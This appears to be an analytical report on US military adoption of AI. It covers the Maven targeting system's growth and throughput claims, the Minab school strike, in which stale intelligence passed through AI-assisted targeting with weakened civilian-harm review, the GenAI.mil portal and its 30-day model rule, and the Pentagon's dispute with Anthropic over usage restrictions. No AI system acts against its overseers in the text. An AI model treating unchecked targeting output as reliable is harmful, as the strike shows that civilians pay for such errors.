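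Most of the growth in Maven's users came near the end. The 2024 contract was for thousands of users. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000, four times as many as in March 2024, according to MeriTalk. That is a doubling about every seven months. Palantir claims a doubling every six months, and CSIS infers from this that Maven will have roughly 80,000 users in 2026. The inference is shaky because the 20,000 were spread over more than 35 software tools, and the Smart System may have been only one of them. Some account holders may also rarely log in. Even 80,000 people would be a small part of a military with about 1.3 million on active duty. The Marine Corps' new licences, described in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, could extend the software much further down the ranks, but they provide only access.

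Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and former naval officer, thinks Maven grew so fast because it had "very little structure". In her view it would have grown more slowly as a programme of record. That can't be tested, but it is consistent with the two-year budget calendar. The informality also meant that the services didn't organise formal training and the computers fell behind. In August 2024 NGA's director said that the system was slowing down because it had far more users but the same computing power as in 2017, according to ExecutiveGov. The Pentagon has since asked for $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for the Smart System and a companion programme that helps commanders manage battles.

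The military adopted the language model much faster than it had adopted Maven itself. It used Claude in the war 15 months after the announcement that the model would come to classified networks. By then Maven already had the data links, security approvals, accounts and many people who knew the software. A more capable model could presumably reach officers by the same route, at least for the tasks that the Smart System covers. But swapping one model for another on a classified network still takes a good deal of engineering. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said so after the department fell out with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude and needed a replacement.

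### NATO's purchase

NATO bought the Smart System for the headquarters that commands its operations, and signed the contract on 25 March 2025. It said at the time that only six months had passed since it first set out the requirement, which made this one of the fastest purchases in its history. It planned to start using the software within 30 days. In June 2026 NATO announced that the system was fully ready, both technically and operationally, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report based on Reuters. From requirement to full readiness therefore took about

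6 + 15 = 21 months

against nearly nine years from the start of Maven to the war with Iran. NATO's officials were not five times as efficient as the Pentagon's. They bought a finished product that American users had spent years testing and improving, and they bought it for one organisation. A better comparison would be with an American command that joined in 2024, and no source gives the date on which any of those came to rely on the system.

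The alliance's members have been slower. Germany and France had not adopted the software for their own forces, partly because they feared depending on an American company while relations with President Trump were tense. In April the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out buying it and said it was unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, replied that customers have full control, that there is no "kill switch" and that the software can run without Palantir staff. Poland seems satisfied with such assurances, as its defence ministry intends to sign a contract that keeps the data under its forces' control. Faster procurement would not resolve Germany's objection, which is about who has access to its data.

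### Targets processed and targets struck

The best-known figures about Maven are for how many targets it can process in a day: under 100 before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 with a language model as well. They all appear to come from one anonymous NGA official interviewed by the journalist Katrina Manson for her 2026 book on the project. CSIS, Steckler and others repeat the numbers, sometimes as a tenfold and then a fivefold speed-up, so their agreement adds no evidence. The official worked for the agency that produces the computer vision, and nobody has published how the targets were counted.

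Processing a target is also different from hitting it. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, which averages

13,000 / 38 ≈ 342 a day

More than 1,000 of the targets were struck on the first day, so the remaining 37 days averaged at most about 324 a day. If Maven had processed 5,000 targets a day throughout, it would have produced 190,000, nearly 15 for each one struck. In that case, something other than processing must have limited the campaign, such as the supply of aircraft, missiles or targets worth striking. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later said that the war had shown the need for a better view of the munitions stockpile, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

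Stanley mixed up the rates at a conference. In AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*, he cites both "more than 1,000 a day" and 13,000 in 38 days. He then compares this with the 13 or 14 targets a day that the Army teaches a single fire-support cell to handle, so he is comparing one team with an entire air campaign.

CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day a tenfold increase on what was possible before the Maven Smart System. A tenfold increase in strikes is hard to accept, because War on the Rocks says that the tempo "more than doubled" that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which would be an odd way to describe a tenfold rise. The evidence that Maven reduces staffing needs is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 war with about 20 people,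 compared with more than 2,000 for the earlier cell. An exercise is easier than a war, but the hundredfold reduction is so large that even a much smaller one in wartime would be substantial.

In the corps' evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, against 84% for human analysts. The models have probably improved since, but according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has no independent way to measure by how much. The labels therefore need checking, and faster targeting leaves less time for it. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 divided the work equally, each person would have to make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

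### Did faster targeting change the war?

Steckler argues that the bombardment struggled to produce good strategic or operational results. He compares counting targets to counting sorties in Vietnam, where hundreds of thousands of attack flights were a notoriously poor measure of success. Later events give his argument some support. By late November 2026, Trump was considering new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Steckler also suggests that targeting may be easier to automate than the other things an armed force must do to fight in a new way.

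Stanley in effect replies that the same campaign succeeded because people reimagined their approach with digital tools instead of following doctrine. A staff that replaces six to ten old systems with one, and cuts hours of work to minutes, has certainly changed how it works. It is more doubtful that the change extends beyond the staff, because the aircraft, the missiles and the idea of opening a war with a huge air attack were all familiar in 2003. Stanley also has an interest in the software's reputation, although he told the same audience that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go".

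The lack of strategic success is weaker evidence against Maven. Software that finds targets can't determine whether bombing them will make a government give in, and a badly conceived campaign would probably disappoint with any targeting system. The lack of success does show that a very large improvement in one military task can barely change the outcome of a war.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Central Command ordered an investigation in March. Officials who took part say it has been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon has not released the report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The public knows about the findings mainly from officials who spoke anonymously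 to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

In their account, the mistake began with old intelligence. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed separating walls by 2017 and a soccer pitch in 2018. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Staff fed the outdated entry into Maven with many others, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

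Several checks that might have caught the error were weak or missing. The White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, so planners had little time. Maven let them do in minutes much of the list-making that had once taken hours. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

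The officials also blame overreliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, which suggests the earlier version did not do this.

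None of this establishes that AI caused the deaths. A list compiled by hand from the same database would have contained the same wrong entry, and human reviewers had missed the school for years. But a slower process might have given somebody time to look at a recent photograph. The report may show how the site rose to the top of the list and who, if anyone, looked at it again.

In September, before the Pentagon had published its report on the Iran school strike, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Pentagon's report would not be published until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In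 late November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still given no official cause. The House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill both contain provisions meant to force the Pentagon to release the report.

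## General-purpose AI models on GenAI.mil and the 30-day rule

GenAI.mil is a website where Pentagon staff can use commercial AI models, such as Google's Gemini, for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025, and about 1.7 million people had used it by the following summer. No other AI tool has spread so fast in the US military. Maven took seven to nine years to become routine at the headquarters it served, whereas about half a million people were using GenAI.mil almost daily within ten months. But most people use GenAI.mil to write memos and reports, while Maven's users were choosing targets.

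### From local chatbots to one website

Military staff already had a few chatbots of their own, including NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and AskSage, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called the older tools "homebrew, bespoke models". About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI of any kind. Emil Michael, the technology chief, blamed the low number on confusion about where to find the tools and what the rules allowed, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

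The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, 54 days after the order to build it. The site began with a government version of Gemini approved for Impact Level 5, the security level for sensitive but unclassified data. A Google executive told Nextgov that the site had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month (*Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). Michael attributes this to people already using chatbots at home and knowing what they could do. The site also required no new equipment or changes to how units were organised, so Horowitz's theory would predict a quick start.

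Growth then slowed. Officials counted 1.2 to 1.3 million users in late April, and Michael put the department's AI users at 1.5 million in May (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). The total was almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and Mazol still put it at 1.7 million in late September. The maximum number of users may be well below the whole workforce, which includes many mechanics and others who rarely sit at a computer.

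On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, originally developed by Elon Musk's xAI, to GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Anthropic's Claude was also meant to be added, but a dispute over limits on its military use prevented this. In November the department was still planning to add more models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

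### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the AI strategy, a six-page memorandum to senior officials and commanders, on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He tells the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries with the companies so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion when buying models in future.

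Hegseth did not specify which models count as the latest, how many people must have them, or whether the deadline applies to each network separately. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he calls for GenAI.mil to offer leading models "at all classification levels", so on a strict reading the rule also covers secret and top-secret networks. On 5 June, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, Trump also required new models to be deployed within a month.

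Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and belongs to Michael's part of the Pentagon. It can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute and refer other obstacles upwards for a quick decision. Hegseth's list of obstacles includes rules on data sharing, security approval, testing, contracting and hiring. The board could therefore excuse a project from a Pentagon testing policy, but not from the federal law that requires realistic combat tests of weapons. It also couldn't let a service start a new programme under a continuing resolution. Hegseth acknowledged the trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

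Meanwhile, the government has been adding requirements of its own. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes guidance under which companies that sell language models to the Pentagon may have to document how the models work and answer complaints about biased or untruthful output within 15 business days. The requirements carry out a presidential order, so the board could hardly waive them, even though Congress didn't write them.

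The strategy also set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations of war against opponents who use AI |
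| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons in hours |
| Project Grant | Change how the department applies and measures deterrence |
| GenAI.mil | Put leading models in the hands of three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Build AI agents for office work |

Each project had to produce a first demonstration with its intended users within six months, which meant by 9 July 2026.

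### How long new models take to arrive

The table compares the public release of several models with their arrival at the Pentagon. The Claude row concerns the version on Maven.

| Model | Public release | On GenAI.mil | Lag | On classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | December 2025 | by 27 April 2026 | about four months | date not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | late April 2026 | about eight weeks | date not given |
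| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | none | date not given |
| ChatGPT Mil | version not named | 31 August 2026 | unknown | date not given |
| Grok for Government | version not named | 31 August 2026 | unknown | date not given |
| Claude | version not named | not added | none to measure | announced November 2024 |

Only one of the three models with a measurable lag met the 30-day deadline. Gemini 3.0 Flash came out before the strategy existed, and the Pentagon announced its addition 108 days after Hegseth signed the strategy (the announcement is reported in Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to the deadline. Some staff had used a preview version for several weeks before the full release, so a generous reading might put its lag near 30 days.

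The same-day release in May is impressive, but it doesn't show that Google's most capable model would arrive as quickly, because "Flash" is the company's name for its faster, cheaper models.

The lag for ChatGPT is unknown because the Pentagon hasn't said which version it received. But GenAI.mil had no OpenAI model before 31 August, so every model OpenAI released between the signing of the strategy and the end of July missed the 30-day deadline there. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February, 203 days before ChatGPT arrived. In mid-June, the company still expected to be ready in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Grok took even longer, since the Pentagon had agreed to add it around the time GenAI.mil opened.

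Much of the work goes into the first model from a new supplier. A former defence official called this work "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers have to find enough computing power, build an environment separate from the commercial product, and track the security conditions that apply to different users. One agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. Google had an advantage because it separates government users from other customers with software rather than separate data centres. It says this lets it get security approval faster than its competitors.

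Once a supplier is in place, its new models can arrive within weeks of release, or even the same day. A far more capable model from Google, OpenAI or Grok's developer could presumably reach the Pentagon's office staff the same way. A shortage of computing power might still hold it back. Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office, said in September that the lack of capacity "scares me" and that the department should pick models of the right size for each job. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with Hegseth's demand for the newest models everywhere.

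Putting models on classified networks is harder because, as Michael points out, secret work needs a specialised cloud cut off from other systems. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies approved to supply frontier models to its most secret networks from one to eight, but approval doesn't mean a company's model is in use. In July ExecutiveGov described products from OpenAI, Google and others as already running on GenAI.mil at classified levels. That seems to confuse the supplier agreements with the website, because in the same report Stanley was only "looking at" higher classification levels for GenAI.mil. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that Mazol still spoke of the secret and top-secret networks in the future tense in late September.

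A separate executive order from June 2026 might let the government start earlier. It calls for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's security teams could use that access, but if they could, they would have up to 60 days instead of 30 to meet the deadline. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

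The government has also held models back. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare reports one analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice. Because the 30-day clock starts at public release, delaying a release shortens the Pentagon's measured lag without getting the model to anyone sooner.

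### The missed demonstrations

In an August article for War on the Rocks, Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed the July deadline for the pace-setting projects and had not said where they stood. The memorandum required monthly reports to the deputy secretary, not to the public, so silence alone would be weak evidence of failure. GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, plainly worked. The other six are in doubt, especially the three for warfighting, which were supposed to show that the new approach could do more than put chatbots on office computers.

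Outsiders have since found it harder to check. Vincent reported that by late November the renamed Super Intelligence Office had removed details of its priorities from its website. An anonymous source said that the Army colonel who had run the Maven Smart System no longer held that job, and suggested that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who had replaced her. Frequent staff changes are normal in the military, but Hegseth had wanted one accountable leader for each project, and that is less useful if outsiders don't know who the leader is.

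### What a user count measures

ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* says the total of 1.7 million covers everyone who has opened GenAI.mil since its launch, so it can never fall. It includes people who logged on only once, and presumably people who have since left the department. The total is 57% of the workforce if the department has three million people, as Mazol says, or 49% if it has three and a half million, as Michael says.

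Mazol's estimate of half a million "power users", who seem to use generative AI nearly every day, is more informative. It suggests that about a sixth of the three million people with access to GenAI.mil use it regularly.

Other official figures are hard to reconcile with this one. In June Michael said that one and a half million people were using AI "every day". The day after Mazol gave the total as 1.7 million, Stanley said that up to two million people used GenAI.mil each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the remark as *more* than two million. A website can't have more users in one week than it has ever had in total, so Stanley may have been counting visits, or one of the two officials may have been working from an old figure.

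The number of prompts gives a rough check. By May, 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 each in a little over five months. Suppose that a regular user sends five prompts on each working day, of which there had been about 115. The total then leaves room for

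57,000,000 / (115 × 5) ≈ 99,000

regular users, even if nobody else sent anything. The five is a guess, and use has probably grown since May, so the sum doesn't refute Mazol's half million for September. Michael's claim is much harder to believe. At just one prompt a day, one and a half million people would have sent 57 million in 38 days.

Officials also disagree about why people log on. The Pentagon's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, calls the growth "organic" and says the department doesn't prescribe how staff use the tools. Jacob Glassman, another research official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil and that staff were under pressure to use it. Under the January strategy, usage also affects which AI projects keep their funding, so managers have a reason to encourage logins whether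 or not the work improves.

The evidence about results consists mostly of examples that officials have chosen.

| Task | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a yearly report to Congress | 200 hours | 5 hours |
| Building a personnel database at Navy Recruiting Command | several years | 3 months |
| Writing a statement of work for a defence laboratory | weeks | hours |
| A cybersecurity task in the 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours | 15 hours |
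| An incident report for the football World Cup | 20 minutes | 90 seconds |

The last two come from MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, which describes a team that sits with a unit, learns how it works and builds an AI agent for it. The team uses other platforms as well as GenAI.mil, so GenAI.mil may not account for all of the results. The team's method is more promising than handing out accounts, because someone who knows the job can tell whether the output is right.

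None of these examples includes a measure of quality. Glassman said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report to Congress in five years, but that was the team's own opinion. He also warned that there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, just as there were none when word processors replaced typewriters. That may be true of the department as a whole, but it is less convincing for a single task such as a report, where someone could time the work and have a reader grade the report without knowing how it was written.

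The savings so far are in routine administration. Early users praised GenAI.mil for memos, slides and award recommendations, and some doubted that it was the "military force multiplier" its leaders had promised. OpenAI and Pentagon officials say they don't want the models on the site used for combat.

### Early adoption without enough testers

In *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Joshua Marcuse argues that the government can now adopt technology early instead of trailing industry. His evidence is the 54-day launch, the number of users and the same-day release of Gemini 3.5 Flash. He expects simultaneous release to become normal, and he thinks the department could make a similar leap in fields such as autonomy and energy. Marcuse is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which supplied the first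 model on GenAI.mil, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

He also claims that the department is ahead of most large private companies. That is plausible, but it is not a very demanding standard. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a survey in which only 36% of American establishments with more than 250 employees had adopted AI. The survey counts workplaces and the Pentagon counts people, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

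Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon was right to clear away many of its old rules, but they argue that a board that waives rules can't fix the department's shortages of machine-learning engineers, computing power, usable data and people to test models. Accrediting the Pentagon's own computing facilities takes six to 18 months, and more than two years for classified or complex ones. The office that was building better tests for AI lost staff to a buyout scheme and a return-to-office order, and the department relies heavily on benchmarks supplied by the companies whose models it is buying.

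Kane and Chaudhry think rushed testing could slow adoption, because soldiers who don't know how a model fails will either trust it too much or stop using it. Hundreds of thousands of people took up new models on GenAI.mil without waiting for independent tests, but an office worker can correct a draft, and a mistake usually wastes only an afternoon. An officer choosing a target may have no time to check the model's output and can't take the decision back. The Navy captain who put off an AI update during the fighting off Yemen behaved as Kane and Chaudhry would expect.

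Their figure of 12 to 18 months for a single security approval may describe new systems on the military's own computers better than a model added to a commercial cloud that already has approval. Gemini went live 54 days after the launch order, and even ChatGPT took less than seven months from its announcement. The department is also testing AI agents that write some of the compliance documents, which could shorten the wait, although people still have to judge whether the system is safe.

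The case for early adoption is therefore strongest for unclassified office work with a supplier the Pentagon already uses. It is much weaker for combat, where the projects missed their deadline and the models need different networks. Even in the offices, training has not kept up with use. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for lessons on GenAI.mil, about one for every 30 users, and there was a waiting list.

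Trump's June memorandum addresses part of the testing problem by calling for standard test methods, a plan for computing power and a reserve of outside experts. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, it does not name an office to make sure that models are reliable or direct any money to that work, and it gives the people deploying the models a month to do so.

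## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Claude is missing from GenAI.mil because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use it for every lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth ordered the military to stop using Claude within six months. The next day, the United States went to war with Iran using targeting software that ran Claude. The Pentagon took a little over seven months to remove Claude. Armed forces that get their most advanced AI from private companies need those companies' consent, and this dispute is the best evidence so far of what happens when a company refuses.

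### The agreements and the two restrictions

The military began using Claude in operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Users could analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with it, but Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic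 could not see or block the military's prompts.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Three possible replacements for Anthropic therefore had Pentagon contracts before the dispute began. But none of the three could work on classified networks until the last week of February 2026, when xAI got approval, according to the NPR report *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (Michigan Public, 2026).

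The dispute started in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy required a similar clause in every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defended them in emails to Emil Michael that Lin describes. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never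 objected to a particular operation. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth held that no company should have a veto over lawful military operations. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that the military would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company, which might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions. If they did say that, the objection is easy to understand, because an officer under missile attack has no time for a phone call. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a say in operational decisions.

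Michael also argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already bar both uses, so Anthropic's restrictions are unnecessary. His claim is too strong for autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve them but does not ban them, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. According to a source in Axios's *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026), Michael was on the phone offering a deal just as Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February. The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers. The dispute over surveillance may have been about this data in particular. The Pentagon presumably considered its use lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not have satisfied Anthropic. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress and the courts, not companies,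 should decide how far lawful surveillance goes.

### The ban and its legal effect

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Anthropic is a danger, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

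President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline had passed. He gave agencies that depended on them six months to stop. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*, Anthropic called the designation "legally unsound" and said that the government had never before publicly applied one to an American company.

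The law is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. His formal designation in March relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | A person may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
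| What it does | Keeps the company out of contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Contractors may have to find, report and stop using the product in government work |
| Ruling | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Neither statute stops an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to design an airliner. CBS News reported that Amodei made this point to customers in March. The boundary is less clear for office work that supports several contracts at once. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that contractors will have to judge such work case by case.

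The courts reached opposite results partly because the statutes use different words. Lin decided that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, which concerns sabotage by adversaries. The appeals court held that the other statute requires no malice. It was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory influence it through updates. The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already on military systems. Claude does not change once deployed, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The remaining risk is a hidden flaw that those tests miss. The government conceded in California that Claude is inherently no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so replacing it with ChatGPT or Grok would not remove this risk.

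The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising the government in public. She pointed out that the ban came the day after Amodei's statement, and that Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court attributed the government's actions to the failed negotiations. Its view is supported by the fact that Amodei had been writing about AI safety for years without penalty, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

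Going into December 2026, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban, but the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its systems and from defence contract work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that this one probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic's relations with the White House have meanwhile improved. Trump met Amodei twice in one week in the autumn and called him "fantastic".

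### How long the replacement took

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | 0 |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days | 6 |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the ban but leaves the Pentagon free to change supplier | 27 |
| 1 May | The Pentagon approves eight companies for its most secret networks | 63 |
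| 8 June | The Pentagon is still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements | 101 |
| 27 August | Hegseth's six months run out | 181 |
| 10 September | Michael says 90% of the classified work has moved | 195 |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

The replacement took about seven months and finished 39 days late. The Pentagon has not explained the delay. The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), and the September entry comes from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

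Claude stayed in use for nearly all of this time. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, cites several people who said that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran about a week before the final announcement, and that it was part of Maven. Michael had told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Perhaps engineers had connected the new models by the summer while some officers kept using the old one, but the Pentagon has published nothing that would confirm this or rule it out. Michael's later wording was also narrower than the October announcement. When asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or supply-chain work (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

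Other parts of the government switched much faster. The Treasury removed Claude within about a week, and the federal personnel office blocked it the same day. In most offices, Claude was probably one of several tools, and staff could use another. In Maven, it worked on the military's own data, and officers relied on it for targeting and for briefing their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the slow removal shows such models are "not just plug and play".

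The replacements also needed security tests and evaluations before anyone could use them on secret networks. Seven months was still quick, since such approvals can take more than a year. It helped that xAI already had its approval and that Maven itself did not have to change. Contractors had to adapt too. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by the investor J2 Ventures were replacing Claude, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Trade associations told Lin that their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

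Nobody has published a comparison of the models on military tasks, so it is unknown whether the military lost any quality by replacing Claude. Michael says that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and find Grok faster than both. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither is a neutral judge, since Michael pushed for the change and Sankar's company carried out much of it.

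### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to let the military use their models in any lawful way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the morning of the ban that he shared Anthropic's red lines, but OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he had a conflict of interest because OpenAI was taking Anthropic's customer.

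Some employees of these companies objected. A group from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In a California brief, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the catastrophic misuse of AI. Neither of these 2026 briefs changed what the employers did. Staff had more influence in 2018, when protests led Google to leave Project Maven, but they were opposing their own company's work, not defending a competitor.

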